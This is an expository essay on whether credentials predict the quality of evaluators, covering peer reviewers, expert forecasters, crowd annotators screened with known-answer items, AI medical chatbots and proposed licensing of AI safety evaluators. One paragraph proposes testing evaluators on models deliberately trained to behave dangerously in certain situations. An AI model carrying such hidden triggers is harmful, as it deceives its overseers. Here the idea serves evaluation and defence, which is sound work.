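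The 24 mentored reviewers averaged 3.5 out of 5 and the 22 without mentors averaged 3.4. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to 0.6. Since reviewers' average scores at the journal have a standard deviation of about 0.7, the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. But it showed no sign of one, and the mentored reviewers' scores fell slightly faster over time. An earlier study at the journal, *Effect of attendance at a training session on peer reviewer quality* (1998), found no improvement after a four-hour workshop.

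Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a systematic review of evidence up to April 2022, found ten randomised trials and concluded that training may have little or no effect on review quality. In one trial, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors, while untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane has little confidence in most of this evidence because the trials were small and may not have measured quality validly.

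### What an editor's rating measures

Most of these studies measure the quality of a review by an editor's rating, which is an unchecked judgement. If the ratings were arbitrary, no credential could predict them, and the weak results above would not show whether credentials predict the quality of a review.

Callaham and three colleagues tested editors' ratings of reviewers in 1998 by sending the reviewers a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Among 124 reviewers, the correlation between average rating and number of flaws reported was 0.53, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. The ratings therefore reflect reviewers' ability to find errors, but also other things.

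Making a review longer can raise its rating, even when the added text is filler. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) took ten reviews from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and padded them with repetition and filler, increasing their average length from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers (senior reviewers who oversee the reviewing of several papers) to rate either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 and the originals 3.73. When two people rated the same pair of reviews and neither gave a tie, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random scoring.

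Editors may also favour reviewers they chose themselves. In *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, a study of neuroscience papers at the journal *PLOS ONE*, editors gave slightly higher ratings to reviewers they had picked than to those the authors had suggested, and they knew who had picked each reviewer. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by having an editor rate each review without knowing who had written it.

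Random error in the ratings also makes their link with credentials look weaker than it is, as it did with the Canadian communication scores. In the 1998 study, only about 20% of the variance in ratings came from differences between reviewers, so even perfect knowledge of every reviewer's ability would explain only that much of the variance in the scores of single reviews. If the *BMJ* was similar, Black's 2% is a tenth of what anyone could have explained, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 with a reviewer's underlying quality. That correlation is more useful than 2% suggests, but it comes from youth and statistical training, not seniority. Callaham and Tercier also repeated their analysis with each reviewer's average score, which is less noisy than a single rating, and their results did not change.

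Another objection is that the journals had already filtered their reviewers. *Annals* stops using people who regularly score 1 or 2, and only 7% of the reviews in Callaham and Tercier's study were unsatisfactory. This is the same range restriction as with the doctors who had all passed their examinations. The newcomers in the mentoring trial had not been filtered this way, yet they scored only slightly below the journal's average of 3.6, so dropping poor reviewers had probably not changed the pool much. But every newcomer had published, so we cannot tell from the *Annals* data how people without the usual credentials would have done.

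### Reviewers without the usual credentials

Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, recruited such people for ICML, another large machine learning conference. They asked master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates to review one unpublished paper each, and 134 did. The papers' authors and members of the research team then judged the reviews. The 52 people whose reviews impressed everyone who read them joined the conference's reviewer pool. The experiment tested people on the work itself, but it was not strictly a known-answer test because nobody had a complete list of each paper's faults.

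The evaluators did not see the candidates' credentials, which were almost unrelated to who was selected. Among the 52 successful candidates, 37% had reviewed before and 23% met the conference's usual publication requirement. Among all 134 candidates, the figures were 36% and 24%.

At the conference, meta-reviewers rated each review from 1 to 3 without knowing how the reviewer had joined:

| Reviewers | Usual route into the pool | Mean rating | Mean length in characters |
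|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | Experience, good past reviewing or a recommendation | 2.11 | 2,953 |
| Self-nominated | Two papers at top venues and past reviewing | 2.02 | 2,647 |
| Novices | A good trial review | 2.26 | 4,759 |

The novices had advantages besides selection. They received mentoring and extra reminders, reviewed three papers each while the others averaged 5.4, and got papers closer to their interests. They also wrote much longer reviews. The padding in Goldberg and colleagues' experiment raised ratings by about 9% of the scale's range, which matches the novices' lead over the rest of the pool. Length could therefore account for much of that lead, although some of the extra text was presumably useful. The novice experiment shows that people who don't meet the usual requirements can review at least as well as those who do if someone selects and supports them, but not how much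 the selection contributed.

A reviewer's past reviews remain one of the better guides an editor has. *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers* (Callaham, 2007), a reply to a reader's letter, explains that good reviewers at *Annals* usually stay good for years, although some decline enough to need watching.

### Expert status and factual accuracy

A well-regarded review can still be wrong. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether high-status experts get more answers right, with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. After brief introductions, participants privately predicted how well they and each of the others would do on questions about their field. They then estimated the answers to five to ten factual questions, drawn from sources such as unpublished experiments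 and regulatory databases. Most discussed their estimates and answered again.

A participant's status was the average of the others' predictions. Status correlated with years of experience (0.49 to 0.84 across the workshops) and agreed closely with participants' ratings of themselves. But its correlation with accuracy was not statistically significant in any workshop, before or after discussion.

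Each workshop had at most 25 participants, so a modest relationship between status and accuracy would have been easy to miss. Higher-status people were somewhat more accurate in four of the six workshops before discussion and in five afterwards. Averaging the six workshops, with more weight for larger groups, gives a correlation between status and accuracy of about 0.19 before discussion and 0.18 after it. Both 95% intervals run from just below zero to about 0.37. Status may therefore be slightly informative, but much less than the participants believed. In most workshops, the group's average answer after discussion was at least as accurate as the initial answers of its most highly regarded member.

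Later studies of expert estimates also found little relationship between credentials and accuracy. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, and neither title, type of employer nor age had a clear relationship with accuracy. People who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants predicted whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work, and their education, publications and experience showed no relationship with accuracy. The overall score on a quiz about statistics and research practice was not a convincing predictor either, but a numeracy test did moderately well,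 which suggests that a test's usefulness depends on what it asks.

### Platform records and professional annotators

On crowdsourcing platforms, a worker's record of accepted tasks serves as a credential. Many customers on Mechanical Turk require 5,000 accepted tasks, which workers say takes about two months to reach, mostly on poorly paid jobs. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) tested whether such requirements improve the work. It divided workers into 15 groups by number of accepted tasks and acceptance rate, and scored their answers against existing labels. The two tasks were finding every mention of two people or things in a document and judging how positive a text was.

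Workers with an acceptance rate below 99% tended to do worse on both tasks. On the first, fewer than a quarter of them did well. Among workers at 99% or above, those with more accepted tasks did better on the first task, but on the second the middle groups did worst. The paper concludes that customers could lower the requirement to 2,500 tasks without much loss of quality. Each group had only about 15 workers, and many others opened the first task and gave up, so those who finished may not be typical. The experiment did not test the Masters badge.

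Researchers can combine a platform record with a test. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) recruited people to mark errors in AI-written text. It first required English as a first language, more than 100 submissions and an acceptance rate above 99%, then invited only those who did well enough on a qualification task.

Recent studies of professionals who rate AI output mostly measure how much they agree, not whether they do better than non-experts who have passed a test. Agreement varies widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 AI responses about mental health. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. Interviews showed that each applied a coherent but different clinical philosophy, so a developer who hired only one of them would train a model on that person's philosophy.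 In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, two experts agreed well about whether a response was soothing (0.80) but less well about whether it endorsed the user's view (0.40).

*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports much higher reliability, from 0.75 to 0.94, for five experts rating diagnoses and prescriptions. Those figures are for the average of all five ratings, which is more reliable than a single rating. The reliability of a single rating is *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*), where *R* is the reliability of the average of *k* ratings, which here gives about 0.37 to 0.76. Reliability was highest for diagnosis and lowest for instructions for taking the medicine. A professional title is therefore a better guarantee of consistent labels where the profession has shared standards for the answer.

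Credentials are most useful when people need specialist knowledge to understand the task. Few people outside the relevant field, however careful, could have graded First Proof's research problems. Formal training can also help with narrower skills. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, people looked for skin damage caused by moisture around a wound. Those with a relevant formal qualification were right 85% of the time, compared with 73% for those with little work experience. Qualification and confidence in one's own diagnoses had a significant effect on accuracy, but years of work and a focus on wound care did not.

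## Examinations and licences for AI systems and those who evaluate them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing examinations. There is an argument that such a score tells us less about a model than about a doctor:

1. Among doctors, higher scores go with slightly fewer deaths.
2. Part of that link comes from what accompanies a high score in people, such as good supervised training, motivation and general ability, and not from the tested knowledge.
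3. A model can score highly without these companions. It learns largely from text and has never looked after patients under supervision.
4. So nobody can assume that the link found in doctors also holds for models.

Suppose a doctor's results equal *aS* + *bC*, where *S* is the examination score and *C* stands for the other things that accompany it. If *C* rises by *d* for each extra point of score, researchers who measure only scores will find that results improve by *a* + *bd* per point. Among models, *C* may not rise with the score, in which case results improve by only *a* per point. A model may also have a much lower *C* than a doctor with the same score.

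The weakest premise is that the companions matter much, because the studies of doctors cannot separate *a* from *bd*. If most of the benefit comes from the tested knowledge, a model with that knowledge should provide most of it. The conclusion also removes only one reason to trust a high-scoring model. It doesn't show that the model is worse than a doctor, which only tests of models can show.

### Examination scores and real users

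Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran such a test with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they normally would at home.

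When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In conversation with participants, they did so in only 66% to 73% of cases. Participants with an assigned model included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, and those without one had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Participants with an assigned model chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as those without one. The models alone chose it 56.3% of the time.

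About 26 percentage points were lost before the model named a relevant condition, and at least another 34 between the model's suggestion and the participant's answer. The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of these participants mentioned further symptoms later. Participants also did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those the participants listed.

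Bean and colleagues also gave the models licensing-examination questions on the same topics as the scenarios. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the models scored higher on these questions than they did with participants, but the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated. When AI-simulated users replaced the participants, they got better results than real people, and their results only weakly predicted how real people would do.

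These findings support the argument's conclusion, but they have limits. Three models that all do well on examinations are too few to show whether a higher-scoring model helps its users more, and much of the variation among the 30 combinations must come from the topics. Participants were acting out a scenario, and people who are actually ill may describe their symptoms more fully. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a written examination question usually supplies the details that a doctor would have to draw out of a patient, so even a perfect score can't show that a model can draw them out. Canada's clinical skills examination tested doctors on this skill.

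Professionals also have trouble using a model's knowledge. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and another in which physicians with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than those without one. In both studies, the AI system did better alone than with a doctor.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 68 multiple-choice examination questions with "None of the other answers". A model that works out the answer should then choose the new option. All six models scored lower on the altered questions, by 9 to 38 percentage points, and the two built to reason at length lost the least. Part of the original scores must therefore have come from recognising a familiar answer. But people may also find the altered questions harder,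 so the drop doesn't measure how far models differ from doctors.

### Utah's staged pilots

Utah lets an AI system treat patients while physicians check its decisions, rather than relying on examinations to decide whether it may prescribe. In October 2026, the state allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The system treats only adults, does not cover severe acne and prescribes only treatments applied to the skin (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). It uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose among preapproved treatments.

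Two other companies, Doctronic and Legion, have pilots for renewing prescriptions. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes the checks on Doctronic, and the Utah Department of Commerce describes those on Legion.

| System | Physician checks before the prescription goes out | Later checks | Required agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla | Every prescription for the first 100 patients | Daily review for 500 patients, then a weekly sample | None announced |
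| Doctronic | First 250 renewals in each class of drug | About 10% at random | None announced |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then a random sample each month | Over 98%, then over 99% |

Each pilot is legally a permission, much like a temporary licence that covers far less of medicine than a doctor's. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office and the relevant regulator can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lasts 12 months, and Nolla's pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

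The staged checks test the system on cases, and it gains independence as it passes through them. The nearest equivalent for a doctor is residency, where supervision also loosens over time. Utah doesn't have to infer how the system will behave from an examination score, because physicians see its decisions about real patients, at least for the conditions and drugs in the pilot.

The answers in this test come from the reviewing physicians, though, not from patients' outcomes. A physician who sees the system's prescription before approving it may accept a choice he or she would not have made alone. Nolla's own evidence is similar. The company told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but that figure doesn't show how serious the disagreements were or who was right.

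High agreement can also hide a failure to catch unsuitable requests. Suppose physicians would refuse one renewal in 100. A system that renewed everything would catch no unsuitable requests, but it would have an 89% chance of meeting Legion's first requirement, which allows up to four disagreements in 250 requests, and a 46% chance of meeting the second, which allows up to nine in 1,000. Legion's other safeguards make such a failure less likely to go unnoticed. Its system must pass patients to a human clinician at signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy, and the company must report every month how many renewals the system denied and any harm to patients.

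Small pilots are also unlikely to reveal rare harms. If Nolla's system made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one such mistake would be 10% among the first 100 patients and 39% among the next 500.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Nolla worked with the board before its own launch. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

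### Credentials for organisations that evaluate AI

Most credentials for AI evaluators concern qualifications, independence and procedure. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, applies to bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, which are the policies and processes that control how a company uses AI. It sets requirements for auditors' competence, impartiality and audit procedures, but does not require auditors to find a given share of known faults. The certification covers the company's management of AI, not the accuracy of its models.

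The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It favoured starting with professionals, and proposed a code of ethics and a framework of the skills they need. A later scheme could turn that framework into an examination with known answers, but the roadmap sets no standard of accuracy.

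The Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, a bill requiring independent audits of AI developers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Two US federal proposals from 2026 give more detail on who may carry out such work, and they differ sharply.

In October, Politico published a leaked draft AI safety bill by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's earlier policy proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had called for developers to engage at least one "qualified independent evaluator". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence, and they could certify themselves. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

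Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who replied that the draft put the company's earlier ideas into legislative language and left out some of what it would like in law.

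The main rival is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". That organization would report at least every six months on whether the developer was adequately limiting catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

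To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would also have to submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary for AI Security, an official at the Commerce Department, would have to find every element of the plan adequate and could take advice from expert panels. Under these requirements, an applicant would not have to show that it has judged known cases correctly.

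The House bill has a second, looser requirement for a wider group of developers, those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending. Each year, a third party would audit whether the developer follows its own safety framework. These auditors would need no licence but must have "demonstrated competence", which under the bill includes experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in model safety. Such experience is a qualification and does not measure how often the auditor is right.

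Accuracy does matter for keeping a licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if a model it had verified turned out not to limit catastrophic risk acceptably, unless the organisation showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This is a test against later results, but it would seldom produce a clear answer. The bill defines risk reduction as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and an evaluator could badly misjudge that balance for years without a catastrophe revealing the mistake. The Under Secretary could also order a further assessment to reproduce or validate an evaluator's findings, which could expose careless work but not a mistake that both assessors make.

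The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, argues that licensed evaluators would build track records. No developer would want one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and the government could take away the licence of one that did biased or shoddy work. But developers would notice false alarms, delays and high prices much more readily than a danger that everyone had missed, so their choices would reward specificity more than sensitivity. Licensing sets a minimum standard but doesn't end the competition that Bullock describes, since developers would still choose their own evaluators. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects licensed evaluators from liability for a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

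The House bill would still let the government add a known-answer test, because the Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements for assessments and the procedures for licensing. To license applicants, the Under Secretary could give them several models, some of which researchers had trained to behave dangerously in certain situations, and count how many of these the applicants found and how many harmless models they flagged. The Commerce Department would need expert staff to design and run such a test, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing too little to set up the office responsible. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, as Hashim describes it, the department would need a new act of Congress to make passing such a test a condition of evaluating models.

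## Screening annotators and weighting experts with known-answer questions

Annotation platforms already test people on cases with known answers, both before giving them work and while they do it. Neither US proposal would require this for AI evaluators. Analysts who combine numerical estimates from experts, for instance about volcanoes or nuclear safety, also ask the experts questions with known answers. They give more weight to the estimates of experts who do well and often none to those of experts who do badly.

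### From the quiz to removal

Appen runs a platform on which customers post labelling jobs and annotators do them for pay. To screen annotators, a customer selects items from the job's data and writes the correct answer and a short reason for each. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 of these gold items per job. They should look like the rest of the work, and each possible answer should be correct about equally often, so that nobody can pass by always choosing the most common one. An item can have two acceptable answers if careful people might disagree. Customers can also skip items that are too subjective or difficult to make good tests.

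The first stage is a quiz made entirely of gold items. Annotators who fail it receive no pay and can never work on that job, according to Appen's *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode*. Those who pass get pages of ordinary work, by default with one gold item on each page. Annotators who get a gold item wrong normally see the correct answer and the reason for it, so gold items also serve as training. If an annotator's accuracy on gold items ever drops below the customer's minimum, the platform removes them from the job and disregards all their answers, according to Appen's *Guide To: Test Question Settings*.

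Sometimes the customer's answer to a test question is wrong, and annotators who answer correctly lose marks. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes how annotators can contest a question and how the customer can correct or disable it. The platform then rescores everyone who got the question wrong, and annotators who failed because of it can return to work.

### Luck in short tests

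Suppose an annotator takes a quiz of *n* known-answer items and gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting exactly *i* items right is C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. The chance of passing is the sum of these terms from the pass mark up to *n*. With a pass mark of 8 out of 10, an annotator who is right 80% of the time passes with probability 0.68 (0.30 for eight right, 0.27 for nine and 0.11 for ten), so the quiz turns away about a third of such annotators. An annotator who is right 60% of the time passes with probability 0.17.

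| Gold items | Pass mark | Chance of passing if right 80% of the time | Chance of passing if right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.58 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 35 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

A longer quiz with the same 80% pass mark keeps out nearly all the worse annotators, but it also lowers the better annotators' chance of passing towards one half, because their ability is exactly at the pass mark. With a pass mark of 70%, midway between the two groups, a longer quiz passes more of the better annotators and fewer of the worse ones.

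The value of a pass also depends on the mix of applicants. If a fifth of applicants are right 80% of the time and the rest 60%, only half of those who pass the 8-out-of-10 quiz are from the better group. A 100-item quiz with a pass mark of 70 raises that share to 91%.

Few annotators would sit an unpaid quiz of 100 items, so platforms spread the test over the work. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings of Appen's platform, then called Figure Eight: a ten-item quiz, a threshold of 70%, and then pages of ten items, one of which is a known-answer ("gold") item. If the quiz counts towards the running score and anyone who falls below 70% has to leave, an annotator who is right 60% of the time has a 38% chance of passing the quiz but only a 10% chance of still being at work after nine pages. For an annotator who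 is right 80% of the time, the chance falls from 88% to about 70%. Repeated checks are good at finding weak annotators, but about a fifth of the better ones who passed the quiz are also removed through bad luck, and the customer loses all the labels those annotators produced.

Thresholds can also weaken incentives. In a talk on crowdsourcing, Ipeirotis (2011) argued that good annotators need only stay just above the threshold, and that customers dismiss people whose work is mediocre but useful. For example, three annotators who are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions produce a correct majority 78% of the time if their errors are independent, which is almost as good as one annotator who is right 80% of the time. Ipeirotis proposed setting each annotator's pay by how many equally accurate annotators a customer would need to reach the required quality, so each of these three would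 earn about a third of the full rate.

### Agreement without accuracy

Screening can select annotators who agree with one another without showing that they are right. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could judge summaries of documents. They started with 200 workers who had more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an acceptance rate of at least 99%. In the qualification task, workers answered six yes-or-no questions about each of three summaries, such as whether it was grammatical and whether it was faithful to the document. The researchers had written the answer key. The last document also contained an instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers, which 62 workers missed. Of the 200 workers, 26 made at most one mistake and went on to an endurance task of rating 40 more summaries on a ten-point scale. The 12 who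 finished it qualified, at a total cost of $514.

Eight of the 12 then completed the main task, which was to score how far one summary covered the information in another. Their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce, compared with 0.08 among 276 workers who met only the platform requirements. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the qualified workers' scores with experts' on 50 of the questions, the correlation was 0.03, with an interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That interval is too wide to show whether the workers were good or bad at the task. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reached 0.83 on the same comparison, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96.

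One likely reason is that neither stage tested workers on the final task. The qualification task had known answers, but to different questions, and the endurance task only required workers to finish. A customer who saw the agreement of 0.53 and treated the workers' shared answers as correct would have had no evidence that those answers were right.

### Gold items with feedback

In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues studied gold items that annotators can recognize because they get feedback as soon as they submit an answer. Annotators drew a box around every face in photographs containing between 1 and 14 faces, and accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered, and counted a missed face as zero.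 With ordinary pay and no gold items, the average score was 73.7 out of 100.

Of the five methods tried, only visible gold raised the average above the baseline, to 75.5. The other four were paying by the number of faces, paying a bonus afterwards, splitting photographs into smaller jobs, and passing them from one worker to the next. Their averages ranged from 56 to 72.

The timing of the gold items affected how long the benefit lasted. When all of them came at the start, as in an entry quiz, quality declined as workers did more photographs. With one gold item for every four ordinary ones, quality held steady. A schedule that began with frequent gold items and then thinned out also kept quality steady, with 11 gold items in the first 100 instead of 20. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from Liu and colleagues that gives a number close to 11, which is that the number of gold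 items should be about the square root of the number of labels an annotator provides.

In the final version, workers saw a running accuracy score, could earn bonuses, and got another gold item immediately after failing one. Those who failed repeatedly could not continue. The average rose to 79.3, mostly through better work on crowded photographs. Some of that gain may come from poor workers leaving rather than from workers improving, since many in the visible-gold groups left after a few photographs. A customer benefits either way, but one who plans to keep the same annotators for years needs to know whether feedback makes them better.

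Workers who are shown which items are gold can tell others. Checco and colleagues showed that colluding workers can identify gold items even when nobody reveals them, because the same few gold items appear more often than ordinary items. In simulations based on records of real jobs, workers who were careful only on the gold items stayed above the 70% threshold and in some cases needed a fifth of the usual time.

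Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. Checco and colleagues hired 244 people to classify customer reviews and told some of them which items were gold. These workers spent more time on the gold items, but their accuracy on the others did not fall. They knew that the requester had given them this information, which may have made them more careful than people cheating in secret.

Appen's option to hide the answers makes them harder for workers to share, but it also stops workers learning from them. Larger gold sets also help, but Checco and colleagues estimated that raising the share of gold items from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a job. In 2011, Oleson and colleagues proposed programmatic gold, in which a program generates many new items with known answers from a few handmade ones. If the generated items differ enough, workers have no repeats to recognise. This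 method suits tasks where a program can change an item and still determine its correct answer, which is harder for medical opinions than for arithmetic.

### Checkable questions inside subjective tasks

Many jobs have no correct answer to put in a gold item, so Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, proposed adding questions with known answers. They first paid workers to rate the quality of 14 Wikipedia articles and suggest improvements. Of the 210 suggestions, 48.6% were useless, such as "None" or the same text pasted under every article. The workers' average rating for each article correlated at 0.50 with the ratings of experienced Wikipedia administrators.

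In a second experiment, different workers had to count each article's references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords before they rated it. Useless responses fell to 2.5%, and the median time per article rose from 1 minute 30 seconds to 4 minutes 6 seconds. The correlation between the workers' ratings and the administrators' was 0.66.

Effort clearly improved, but it is uncertain whether judgement did. With only 14 articles, the 95% interval for the second correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the first correlation falls well inside it. The second experiment also averaged about 20 ratings per article, compared with 15 in the first, which removes more noise. A rater can pass the counting questions without being able to tell a balanced article from a slanted one.

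Most of the reasons Kittur and colleagues give for the improvement concern effort. The questions made faking as laborious as honest work, and workers could tell from them that somebody would check. Another reason concerns judgement, since the questions directed workers to an article's references and structure, which administrators also look at when they assess it. But this could bring ratings closer to the experts' by getting workers to reward long reference lists, and those workers would misjudge a well-referenced article that was false. A customer can therefore use these questions to exclude people who have not read the material, but needs other evidence that the rest judge it well.

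### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the 1980s, uses questions with known answers to test experts whose other estimates nobody can yet check. Each expert answers two sets of questions. The questions of interest are those for which a decision-maker needs an estimate but lacks adequate data. The calibration questions come from the same field, and their answers are unknown to the experts but known to the analyst, or soon will be. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example of a calibration question from a study of food-borne illness. Experts had to estimate how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested in 2016 contained salmonella, and the correct answer was 200.

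Experts give three numbers for each question: a 5th percentile, which they think the true value has only a 5% chance of falling below, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals, to which the expert has in effect assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The first score, statistical accuracy, measures how well the true values fit those probabilities. Let *s*ᵢ be the share of true values that fell in interval *i*, *p*ᵢ the expected share and *n* the number of questions. The analyst calculates

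*D* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ),

which is zero for a perfect fit, and then finds the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*nD*. This is a p-value. It says roughly how often an expert whose probabilities were right would fit at least this badly by chance.

Take two invented experts who answer ten calibration questions:

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th percentile to median | Median to 95th percentile | Above 95th percentile | Statistical accuracy |
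|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Expert B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.014 |

Half of the true values fell outside B's ranges, when only one in ten should have, so B is badly overconfident.

Experts could get a good score for statistical accuracy by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ones. It compares the expert's probabilities with a background distribution chosen by the analyst, often one that spreads probability evenly over all plausible values. If *p*ᵢ is the expert's probability for interval *i* and *r*ᵢ is the background probability, the score for one question is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ). Suppose the plausible range for the beef question is 0 to 1,000. Expert A answers 100, 250 and 700, which scores 0.37. Expert B answers 400, 500 and 600, which scores 1.15, even though the true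 value is well outside B's range.

An expert's weight is proportional to their statistical accuracy multiplied by their average informativeness over the questions. If A and B were as informative on the other nine questions as on this one, their products would be 0.20 and 0.016, and A would get 93% of the weight. Statistical accuracy has much more effect on the weights because it can vary by orders of magnitude, while informativeness usually varies by a small factor. In most applications, the analyst also gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff, which is chosen to give the combined estimate the best score.

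The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' whole probability distributions for each question of interest. Averaging their percentiles is simpler but can give absurd results. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider unlikely. On the beef question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200 even with equal weights.

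### The evidence for weighting

Experts vary widely in how well they do on calibration questions. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) report that performance-weighted combinations of experts beat equally weighted ones in 32 of those studies, as measured by the product of the statistical accuracy and informativeness scores. But this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours performance weighting.

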